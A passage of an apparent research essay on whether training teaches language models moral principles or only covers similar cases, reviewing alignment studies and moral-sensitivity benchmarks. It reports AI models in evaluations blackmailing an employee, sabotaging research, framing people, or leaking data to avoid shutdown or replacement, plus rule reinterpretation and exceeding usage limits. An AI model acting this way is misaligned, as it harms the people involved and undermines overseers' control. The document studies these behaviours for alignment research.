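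This fits neither of the original views well. Each heuristic is a small rule that applies to many sums, including some that were not in the training data, and the model recombines heuristics for every problem. But none of them represents what addition is. Varma and colleagues assumed that their task had no intermediate circuits of this kind. When partial shortcuts are efficient and together get nearly everything right, training may put little pressure on the model to replace them with a rule.

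The result applies to short problems that models from 2024 and earlier answered without writing out steps. A model that writes out column addition may be following a procedure in its written steps even if it uses heuristics to add each pair of digits. In moral cases, a model could use heuristics such as "forged documents are bad", "small print is suspicious" and "fiction is fine", and get most verdicts right without estimating what a reader will believe.

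### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network can also predict almost perfectly without learning the principle that explains its predictions. Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses by a law of gravity that also applies to many other things. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the law of gravity. The network, a transformer with 109 million parameters, was trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions, each from a different solar system. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

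They then fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already represented gravity should need only a few examples to predict forces. When Vafa and colleagues gave the network 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They trained it further on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. For five samples of systems they got five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

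The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer. A light planet and a heavy one follow nearly the same path around a sun, so positions reveal little about a planet's mass. But positions do reveal distance, and three of the five formulas did not contain distance.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in the board game Othello. When networks trained to predict moves were fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had kept little information beyond what they needed to predict legal moves. This qualifies the earlier finding that researchers could read the board from Othello-GPT's activity, since a network can contain such information without using it when it learns a new task. A model trained only on verdicts about deception might likewise track just enough about a situation to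 tell "misleading" from "honest", and be of little use for predicting which readers will be misled and what they will believe.

More data of the same kind may not close the gap. The transformer had already trained on 20 billion tokens of orbits, and *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the reason for the failure was still unclear. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a different kind of network recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. The training task may matter as much as coverage. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict positions, so the transformer's task did not require it to represent force.

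### What would show that a rule had formed

High accuracy on new cases is weak evidence that a network has formed a rule, because the bag of heuristics and the orbit predictor both achieve it. Combining several of these methods would give stronger evidence. For the principle about false impressions, researchers might look inside the network for an estimate of what a reader will believe. To avoid the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified, the researchers would first decide how simple the map from the network's activity to this estimate has to be.

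Researchers could locate the model's estimate of what readers will believe using only letters and diplomas, then remove it and see whether the model also gets worse at judging charts and cropped photographs. If the model can no longer read the charts correctly, the removal did too much general damage for the result to be informative. A second test, of the kind the orbit predictor failed, would fine-tune the model on a few examples of a new question that depends on the same estimate, such as how much a misled buyer would overpay. If the model has a rule about readers' beliefs, it should learn this quickly, and its answers should follow one pattern across different sets of cases.

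Finding a compact circuit for modular addition does not establish that a similar one exists for deception, because, unlike addition, the principle about false impressions has exceptions. In Varma and colleagues' theory, each exception makes the general circuit less efficient, so more data is needed before training favours it over memorisation. If labellers disagree, the model will also have to memorise some verdicts that fit no rule. The small network also went through its data thousands of times, whereas developers of large models commonly use most of their data only once.

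Unlike a network trained from scratch, a language model may already represent what people believe, because its training data includes so many stories and arguments in which people's beliefs matter. The general circuit would then only have to connect existing parts, which might require little change to the network.

If a network learns whichever solution requires less storage, the company should choose cases that a shortcut can handle only by storing exceptions. Another hundred forged diplomas would not help, because the shortcut "object to forged documents" already handles them correctly. A forged diploma used as a stage prop, or an accurate letter arranged to mislead, would require a separate exception. Such cases do not always improve small networks, as Dasgupta and colleagues found when correctly labelled reviews made a classifier worse. But without them, training does not favour the principle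 over the shortcut.

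## Training on reasons compared with training on more examples

A model can learn that forgery is not always wrong from an example in which a forged diploma is used as a stage prop. The company could also train its model on text that explains why the prop is acceptable, for instance because nobody in a theatre relies on the diploma. The two views disagree about how much such an explanation should help in situations unlike those in training.

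Anthropic published two studies in May 2026 that compare training on reasons with training on more examples. Both report a misalignment rate, the share of test runs in which a model takes the harmful action available to it. In the best-known test, the model handles a company's email and learns from the messages that the company is about to shut it down. It also learns that Kyle, the employee in charge of the shutdown, is having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail him. In other tests, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

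### Ten thousand correct refusals

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, which took the harmful action in 22 percent of runs on average across three such tests. For their first attempt at training, they had Claude write tens of thousands of situations very similar to the tests, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option. The misalignment rate fell only to 15 percent.

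Next they kept the same kind of situation and changed the responses. They gave the model an extra instruction when generating the new responses, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They removed the instruction before training, so the trained model saw only the resulting responses.

The AI behaves well in both sets of transcripts, but it reasons more about ethics in the second. In a transcript from the first set, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats could sabotage a rival system. It lists the facts of the case at length, then rules out sabotage in two sentences. In a transcript from the second set, an AI could falsify performance data. It works through its obligations, notes that the performance measure is unfair, and decides to say so openly through the proper channels. Training on responses produced with the best instruction reduced the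 misalignment rate to about 3 percent. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

This is hard to explain if coverage means only the situations included, because both sets covered the same situations and showed the same choice. But the responses are also training data. A response that discusses deception, rules and human oversight has more in common with a new dilemma than a brief refusal does, so a defender of the coverage view can say that the second set covered more. The 3 percent may also make the result look slightly better than it is, since the researchers used the same tests to pick the best of several instructions they tried.

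### Advice about someone else's dilemma

Kutasov and colleagues then wrote a training set that looked much less like the tests. In it, a user asks the AI for advice about a dilemma in which the user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The AI only has to give a thoughtful answer. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of the situations that resembled the tests.

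| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, harmful action declined (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Situations like the tests, with ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples (about 85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the step that rewrote the users' questions | 2% |
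| Advice to users, without the step that rewrote the AI's responses | 19% |

The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many more kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. This comparison is weaker because Anthropic changed many other things between the two models.

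These results support the distinct-competence view, because what the model learned from giving advice carried over to situations where it was tempted and could act. But the advice data resembled the tests more than its format suggests. To create the data, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for relevant principles from the constitution. Claude then wrote dilemmas to test those principles.

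In one randomly chosen example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The AI declines to name a figure and says the people responsible for the grid should decide. The example has the same underlying structure as the blackmail test, although nobody is blackmailed. Both involve an AI system, a good reason to bypass human control, and the case against doing so.

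Researchers could measure whether the advice was really far from the tests. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) does this for a harmful kind of generalization. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly when asked unrelated questions. The paper measured how far each question was from the bad examples in the representation space of the model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model was less likely to misbehave on questions that were farther away.

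This is good evidence for coverage, because the researchers measured the distances in the model before the behaviour they wanted to explain had appeared. The same measurement could be applied to Anthropic's data. If the advice lies nearer to the blackmail test than the 10,000 refusals do, coverage would explain why the advice worked so well. If it lies farther away, its success would be much harder to explain by coverage.

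### What the rewriting added

The last row of the table complicates the claim that reasons caused the improvement. Claude first drafted each piece of advice under an instruction to follow the constitution, then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit that section as closely as possible. Without the rewriting step, the misalignment rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training.

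The situations were the same with and without the rewriting, so they cannot explain the improvement. But the drafts also gave advice about ethical dilemmas, presumably with some reasons. The comparison therefore shows that the quality of the responses matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of better explanations, because the rewritten advice may also have been more cautious or more consistent across cases. A cleaner test would train another model on the rewritten responses with the explanations removed and the recommendations kept.

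Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that it had written and rewritten itself, so it could already produce excellent advice when the constitution was in its context. Training led it to act on the same considerations when nothing in the situation pointed to them. Similarly, most of Gick and Holyoak's participants could use the fortress story only after a hint. The training therefore seems to have mostly taught the model to use abilities it already had, which would help explain why 3 million tokens were enough.

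### The diagnosis of missing coverage

Kutasov and colleagues explain the original blackmail largely by gaps in coverage. Almost all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. They suggest that when safety training does not cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour apparently depended partly on the name.

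To widen the coverage, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to their tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. They left the users' requests unchanged, and the tools were of no use for any of these requests. Still, the model improved on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests slightly but significantly faster than it did with the original tasks. The change added variety but no explanations, so this result favours the coverage view.

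Another method gave the model reasons without any demonstrations in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, together with stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The stories may work because they can describe a character's motives as well as its actions, but Kutasov and colleagues are not sure of this and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

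The researchers also checked whether the models had merely memorised the constitution. Models that remembered its contents better also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often. This is encouraging, but the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more training could have improved all three scores separately. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. They had learned more about Claude's values than they had adopted.

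The gains lasted through later reinforcement learning, at least when that training aimed to prevent harm. But they do not guarantee good behaviour everywhere. After the progress on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic explored a wider range of simulated deployments and again found concerning behaviour.

### Cream cheese and Brie

The second study concerns model specs, documents such as Anthropic's constitution in which developers state how their models should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) argue that demonstrations alone often don't determine what a model should learn from them. They add a stage between general training and fine-tuning in which the model reads varied synthetic documents about the spec and the reasons behind it.

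To illustrate the method, they fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical conversations in which the assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by the value of affordable, accessible things, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for American culture.

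The two models then differed on subjects that the cheese conversations never mentioned. The first model's answers favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second's were more pro-American on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly. So both the documents and the conversations contributed, and the documents determined how the models extended the conversations to other subjects.

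In Tenenbaum's terms, the cheese conversations fit several hypotheses equally well, and the documents singled one out. This is consistent with the distinct-competence view, because a stated reason changed the model's behaviour in distant cases while the demonstrations stayed the same. A defender of the coverage view can reply that the documents only moved cheap cheese and cheap transport closer together in one model's representation space.

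The experiment also shows that a model may need to understand little to follow a reason. The two explanations conflict, and each model adopted the one it was given. To apply the first explanation to new cases, a model only had to notice which option cost less. Hills would require more for understanding, such as recognising when the cheaper option makes a product less accessible.

### Documents before demonstrations

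Li and colleagues next tested the method on two openly available Qwen models. They wrote a spec about self-preservation and protecting one's goals. It explains, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations without tools. In the tests, the model handled a company's email, came across information that it might be replaced, and could leak confidential data or endanger an employee to avoid replacement.

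They compared their method with the first stage of deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024. In that stage, a model learns from demonstrations of reasoning about how to follow the spec before answering.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

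Documents alone and demonstrations alone both fell well short of the combined result. Documents followed by demonstrations without written reasoning also did better than demonstrations with written reasoning. Where a reason appears in training may therefore matter, as well as whether it appears. The full deliberative alignment method then adds reinforcement learning, so these figures don't show how it would have compared.

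Li and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. After training on the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same misalignment rate. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer if the demonstrations contained no reasoning, and 10 times fewer if they did. These ratios exclude the 41 million tokens of documents, so total training text falls by a smaller factor.

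With enough data, demonstrations with written reasoning caught up with the method that used documents on Qwen3. Both methods brought the misalignment rate close to zero, so the test could no longer distinguish them. Li and colleagues say that harder tests are needed. The result favours the coverage view to the extent that more examples made the documents unnecessary. But the examples, like the documents, supplied reasons, so the result does not show that examples without reasons would catch up.

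The tests also overlapped somewhat with the documents. The demonstrations did not resemble the tests, but the spec discussed self-preservation, the motive the tests were designed to provoke. The method is meant for models that have not yet learned to act as an assistant, but Li and colleagues applied it here to models that had. In the comments on *model spec midtraining*, a copy of the post on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers explained that they wanted to see whether the method worked on finished models.

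### Explanations against subrules

Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison between reasons and coverage, using three specs built on the same five rules. The first stated only the rules and what they required. The second added an explanation of the values and motives behind each rule. The third instead divided each rule into many subrules, which made it as long as the second. They generated the same amount of training text from each spec and trained Qwen models on it.

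For the company's principle, the explained version would include the reason that people act on what they come to believe, so an accurate chart can wrong someone as a lie does. The version with subrules, which are the natural remedy on the coverage view, would have rules against cutting an axis to exaggerate a difference, cropping a photograph to hide something important, or quoting half a sentence to reverse its meaning.

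Adding explanations and adding subrules each lowered the misalignment rate compared with the bare rules. Li and colleagues trained each version four times to measure chance variation. They do not claim in their summary of the findings that explanations produced a lower overall rate than subrules. The experiment would refute the distinct-competence view if that view implied that subrules are useless.

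The two additions differed more clearly in how models reasoned about the rules. Some models trained on the bare rules reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify a harmful action, which Li and colleagues call policy misuse. For example, a model could reason that keeping a confidential file secret creates a false impression, so the company's principle requires it to publish the file.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
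|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

Someone who knows what a rule is for can see that such a reading defeats its purpose, whereas a longer list of rules gives a model more wording to reinterpret. The distinct-competence view would predict this result. But policy misuse is only one kind of bad reasoning that Li and colleagues looked for, and the difference on Qwen3 is just two percentage points. The explanations also told the models why they should follow the rules at all, so they may have worked partly by addressing misuse directly. In that case, part of their advantage came from covering misuse better than the subrules did.

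The comparison would better distinguish the two views if the tests avoided everything mentioned in the explanations and subrules, and included cases like the novelist's chart, where the reason for the rule is absent.

The two May studies are not independent. Kutasov also helped supervise the work on model specs, which Li and Wichers did in a fellowship program at Anthropic. Anthropic has argued publicly for explaining rules to its models, and in *Teaching Claude Why* it tested its own models with its own evaluations. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that details of their training set-up may matter in ways they have not documented.

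### Attempts at other companies

The closest thing to an outside replication is Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, an informal report on work with Gemini 3 Flash. The team adapted both Anthropic methods by training the model on documents that describe its good traits and on single answers to people who need difficult advice. They then tested it in situations that differed from this training in several ways. In one, the model acts as a therapist while another model plays a client who tries to get the therapist to confirm their delusions. In another, an automated auditor puts increasing pressure on the model over five turns.

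The advice conversations improved results on all four safety tests, though only mildly on some, and the documents improved results on most of the tests. So another company also found that training on advice can transfer to distant situations. But the team did not compare training data with and without reasons. Li also gave feedback on the report, so it was not fully independent.

Training on documents was difficult. The team spent weeks without good results, and its early models could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. The team separately tried to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, but it began to do so for everything, including "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but they all showed cases where asking was appropriate, so the model did not learn to ask only when a request was unclear.

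On the coverage view, the remedy would be to add contrasting cases in which the model simply answers a clear question. The team found that mixing in ordinary conversations helped with problems of this kind. They also had the most success with a document that explained how to weigh the traits against one another and when not to follow them. They did not test this explanation's contribution separately, so either remedy may account for most of the improvement.

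OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports mostly negative results for a related method. Researchers trained a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents describing fictional AIs that choose the right action and explaining why they avoid the alternative. They trained a second model on documents about AIs that choose the wrong action, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar tasks.

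On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the model trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs usually behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third model. In tests where the models acted on their own, the three did not differ significantly on average. The effect weakened as the tests became less like the training data, as expected under the coverage view, even though the documents contained reasons. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about alignment may have made the topic more prominent to the model.

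OpenAI's result contradicts the Anthropic studies less directly than it seems to. OpenAI's documents told stories rather than explaining a spec, and OpenAI did not follow them with demonstrations of good behaviour. Li and colleagues also found that documents alone achieved little compared with documents and demonstrations together. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Kutasov and colleagues followed theirs with training against harm. OpenAI also raises the possibility that such documents make models better at recognising tests rather than better behaved, which is a concern for all these studies.

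*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) instead trains models to reason about whatever principles they receive with a request. In pairwise comparisons on principles that were not in training, the trained models' answers won 82.5 to 94.7 percent of the time against models that only had the principles in their instructions, and 66.8 to 86.9 percent of the time against models that were also told to reflect on them. The advantage extended to medical and financial principles. This looks like a general skill, much as the rule-following method for arithmetic taught a model to work from written rules. But winning these comparisons does not show that a model would behave well under temptation, and the models did not have to work out which principles applied.

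### Why safe behaviour is harder to copy

Demonstrations may also have reached their limits so early in Anthropic's first experiment because safe behaviour is unusually hard to learn from them. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that the right way to do a task safely can vary much more between tasks than the right way to do it regardless of safety.

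Imagine a drone that has to fly to a given point. If safety doesn't matter, it flies straight there, and moving the target slightly changes the route slightly. If it has to avoid a restricted block on the way, the same small change may mean that it should pass on the left instead of the right. Mathematicians describe this sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant, the greatest ratio between a change in the answer and the change in the task that caused it:

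L = the largest value of (difference between two answers) / (difference between the two tasks)

Good coverage requires many more training tasks when L is large, as a rough calculation shows. If the nearest training task is at distance d, the right answer may differ from the one learned there by as much as L × d. If L doubles, the training tasks must be twice as close together to keep this difference below the same limit. When tasks vary along ten independent dimensions, halving the spacing takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as many training tasks.

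Slutzky and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a simple type of control problem, in which a controller must perform well despite disturbances. Under some technical conditions, L for the safe controller is at least a certain multiple of L for one that ignores disturbances. This multiple can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be smaller than 1, in which case the theorem does not show that safety is harder. In their simulations, L was consistently larger for the safe controller, even when the conditions did not hold.

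They then trained agents to imitate either a teacher that took safety into account or one that ignored it. In one experiment, a small network flew a simulated drone. In the other, a language model with a billion parameters worked with customer records, and the safety requirements included telling users before saving personal information and warning them about invalid email addresses. The table shows the average error in imitating the teacher, on a different scale for each experiment.

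| Task | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Drone | Avoids restricted areas | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Drone | Prepares for disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Customer records | Takes safety into account | 16.5 | 25.9 |

The agents learned to copy both kinds of teacher about equally well on the training tasks, but copied the safe ones much less accurately on new tasks. Success on the training tasks is therefore a poor predictor of safety on new ones. Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough. They suggest looking for representations of tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relation between the two.

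That suggestion narrows the difference between the two views again. If the drone represented which side of the restricted block was clear, small changes in its coordinates would no longer require large changes in its route. A defender of the coverage view would call this a better representation space, while an opponent would say that the drone had acquired a reusable part. An explanation might help a language model form such a representation, but Slutzky and colleagues did not test this because their agents learned only by imitation.

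### When permission changes

Learning from demonstrations is not the only alternative to learning from reasons. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a version of Qwen with 4 billion parameters by letting it attempt tasks and penalising it for breaking their rules. In a typical task, the model completes computing jobs with the help of an outside service. The instructions limit how often it may use the service, but nothing stops it from going over the limit, and doing so earns more reward than any permitted strategy. Shen changed the reward to

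reward = value of the work − violation

where "violation" is 1 if the model broke a rule at any point, and 0 otherwise. The model received no examples of good behaviour and no prescribed way to reason about safety.

Shen tested the models on pairs of tasks that were identical except for how much use of the service the instructions allowed.

| | Before training | Rewarded for work only | Penalised for violations |
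|---|---|---|---|
| Low limit: finished the task without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| High limit: made lawful use of the extra allowance | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |

The second row matters because a model could avoid violations by using the service as little as possible. The penalised model instead adjusted its use to the limit. In one pair of tasks, it made 9 requests under the low limit and 17 under the high one, where it completed all of the work. Like the test with the novelist's chart, Shen's test requires the model to stop holding back when the reason for restraint is gone.

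What the model learned also carried over to different kinds of work. In one set of 32 new tasks, the model had to publish a piece of work with valid evidence for it, and the rules about evidence changed during the task. For example, the owner might replace a validation rule after the work had passed, which invalidated the old report and approval. The model trained with the penalty on computing tasks completed 89.1 percent of its attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1 percent for the model trained only to do more work. When an approval created new obligations, the figures were 62.5 and 27.1 percent.

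Part of this gap may come from the comparison model, which had learned to break rules in the earlier tasks because it was trained for work alone. Shen also used related methods to build the training tasks and these tests. Still, the model kept track of changing conditions in unfamiliar work, which a defender of the distinct-competence view can say a fixed habit of caution would not have allowed. Defenders of the coverage view can reply that the model learned to do this from many attempts and their consequences, without anyone explaining the reasons for the rules.

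If Shen's result holds for larger models, explanations are not the only way to teach a model that a rule depends on conditions. But Shen's instructions stated which requirements applied, so the model had to follow them as the situation changed but did not have to discover that they mattered. A user who asks the company's model for a chart with a cut axis doesn't tell it which requirements apply.

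## Spotting what matters in an unfamiliar situation

People who write moral tests usually give a model the same help as Shen's instructions did. They describe a situation so that the feature that makes a principle apply is obvious.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) call this ability moral sensitivity, which means picking out the morally relevant features of a situation from unfiltered information. They consider it a prerequisite for genuine moral skill. A model that weighs reasons perfectly will still draw the satisfaction chart if it doesn't notice that the chart will give readers a false belief.

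### What a vignette gives away

Researchers mostly test moral reasoning with vignettes, short stories about someone who faces a choice. Kilov and colleagues argue that most vignettes are prehighlighted, which means that the writer has already marked what matters. They list five ways in which writers do this:

- They include only details whose moral importance is obvious.
- They use words that carry a judgment, such as "steal", "lie" or "save".
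- They end with a dilemma and a question that forces a choice.
- They leave out details that catch the eye but don't matter, such as the weather or brand names.
- They rely on readers to assume, as people do in conversation, that anything mentioned is relevant.

A version of the chart case with the key detail already pointed out might read, "A salesman wants to win customers with a misleading chart. Should the assistant help him?" A model could answer correctly just by linking the word "misleading" with refusal. A real user would not use that word, and might say as much about the colours and the deadline as about the axis.

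So a high score on prehighlighted vignettes may overstate a model's ability to spot what matters, because the writer has already picked out the relevant details. A learner that relies on similarity may also score misleadingly well, since a story containing the word "lie" resembles other stories about lies. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar raise the related concern that existing tests focus mainly on whether a model's judgments match people's.

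### The volunteer at the cat rescue

Kilov and colleagues' first experiment used 12 vignettes from earlier research. In one, a technology reviewer finds a company's product poor and possibly harmful, and must either criticise it publicly or keep quiet. Six language models and a group of ordinary people listed up to five morally relevant features of each vignette. They also weighted the features, gave reasons for them, recommended an action and identified other information that would be useful. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs.

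The second experiment used 12 new stories from an unpublished collection, so that no model could have trained on them. The stories mixed relevant features with irrelevant details, and the researchers had GPT-4o remove morally loaded words. In one story, which seems to be about a cat, a volunteer called Ethan visits a home that wants to adopt it. The story mentions recent rain, a wrinkled shirt, a passing train and barking dogs. It never uses the word "neglect", but it also describes three thin children in worn clothes who try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw.

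Kilov and colleagues gave each system a score β, with ordinary people at 0. Under their statistical model, the chance that a judge prefers the system's answer to the ordinary person's is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

The table converts their scores for identifying relevant features into these chances. Fifty percent would mean that the two were equally good.

| System | Published vignettes | New stories |
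|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Professional philosophers | Not tested | No clear difference |

On the published vignettes, no model did significantly worse than ordinary people at any of the five tasks. On the new stories, three models did worse at identifying the relevant features, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting them. None did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

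The philosophers, all specialists in moral philosophy, did no better than ordinary people on any measure, which surprised the researchers. The judges were members of the public and may not have valued what a specialist adds. A defender of the coverage view could also argue that both groups have plenty of everyday experience, and that only the philosophers have long practice at stating reasons, which may not help anyone notice a neglected child.

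Kilov and colleagues call the change between the experiments a striking reversal, but even Claude's answers would win about four comparisons in ten. The human answers were also the best of several written for each story, whereas each model's answer was its first. Differences in style may also have influenced the judges.

The larger difficulty is that the new stories differed from the old ones in three ways at once: they were unfamiliar, lacked loaded words and included irrelevant details. The models may have done well on the published vignettes partly because those vignettes were in their training data. To separate these causes, researchers could write a new story in two versions, one that points out the relevant feature and one that doesn't.

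The results slightly favour the coverage view, since several models did better on familiar material than on unfamiliar material. They also fit a version of the distinct-competence view in which noticing is one part of moral understanding and these models were weak at it. A broader training set could have produced the same pattern if most of its moral stories were as tidy as the published vignettes. Training on more untidy accounts of ordinary life might then remove the weakness, but nobody tested this.

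### A thousand stories with distractions

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (July 2026) reported more encouraging results for eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They reasoned that a morally sensitive model should list the same features for a story with or without irrelevant distractions, so they did not ask anyone to judge the answers.

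They used GPT-5.4 to write the stories and kept 1,000, which covered five kinds of moral concern, such as harm and loyalty, in four social settings. They then added distractions in five ways. In three conditions, a short unrelated narrative (unpleasant, neutral or pleasant) came before the story. In the fourth, the story itself contained extra details. In the fifth, the story followed an unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot.

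In one story, Anika's family gathers every New Year to divide up the care of its older members, but she wants to pay an agency instead. The altered version adds that she is a nurse, that a clock ticks and that a spoon taps a glass. Two experts checked 30 of the altered stories and agreed almost completely that the additions made no moral difference.

The distractions did change how many features the models listed, by a statistically significant amount in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and condition. The six exceptions were Nemotron 3 Super with unpleasant narratives, neutral narratives and earlier conversations, and Gemini, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.6 Plus with extra details. The researchers do not report whether the lists grew or shrank, or by how much, and with 1,000 stories even a small average change can be statistically significant.

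To compare what the lists said, Kilov and colleagues used a separate model to turn text into points with 4,096 coordinates. They measured the similarity of two points a and b by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A value of 1 means the two point in the same direction. For each feature in one list, the researchers found its closest match in the other list, then averaged these values. Lists for unrelated stories averaged between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, while lists for the same story with and without distractions averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. So the features stayed much the same even when their number changed. The measure can detect a serious failure, since a far smaller model from 2024, tested as a check, scored at or below the level for unrelated stories in several conditions.

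Average similarity might still hide a small difference that matters. Suppose a model lists ten features of a story, and nine have matches with a similarity of 0.86 in its list for the distracting version. If the tenth has nothing closer than 0.61, the average is still 0.835. In the chart case, the missing feature could be the false impression. A stricter test would compare the difference between the two lists with how much a model's lists vary when it reads the same story twice without distractions.

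Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model could pass by giving the same generic list for everything, with or without distractions. The lists for unrelated pairs differed more, which makes this less likely. But the test shows only that a model's answer is stable, not that it is right. For evidence that models do well on stories without distractions, the researchers relied on earlier studies.

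This kind of stability counts against a crude coverage view, in which a story's setting and incidental details determine where it falls relative to the training data. It does little to distinguish the more careful versions of the two views, since both predict it. A broader training set could easily have produced the same result, because ordinary text is full of irrelevant detail and long conversations often change subject. A model trained on enough of both would have had much practice at ignoring such distractions.

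### Whether the two studies conflict

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, describe recent conclusions about models' moral competence as broadly pessimistic. Kilov and colleagues present their 2026 findings as evidence against that pessimism, including their own from 2025. The newer models may well be better, but no model appeared in both studies, and the studies measured different things. People in the 2025 study judged whether a model's list was better than a person's, while the 2026 study used a formula to measure whether a model's list stayed the same.

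More importantly, the researchers removed loaded words from the stories in 2025, but in 2026 they added details and kept the original wording, which often gave the answer away. Anika's story, for example, ends by saying that she must decide whether respecting family structures is an obligation or whether loyalty can mean revising inherited roles, and the version with the ticking clock keeps that sentence. The selection process also favoured stories whose vocabulary most clearly expressed the intended moral concern.

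So the stories in the 2026 study still largely pointed out which features mattered. That study shows that models retain features a story points out, while the 2025 study tested whether they could find features it doesn't. A model could do the first and fail at the second, so both results could be true of the same model. Giving the 2025 stories to the newer models would help settle this, although the stories are now public and may be in their training data.

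Neither study tested whether a model notices a moral problem without being asked to look for one. In both, researchers told the models to look for morally relevant features, the kind of hint that most of Gick and Holyoak's participants needed. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* has the same limitation. It says the best models have a moral perception that earlier systems lacked, and recommends that doubters give one of them any moral problem. But a user who presents something as a moral problem has already done part of the perceiving. To test a model without the hint, researchers could ask it to produce the chart and see whether it raises the moral problem.

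### When a right answer may be an imitation

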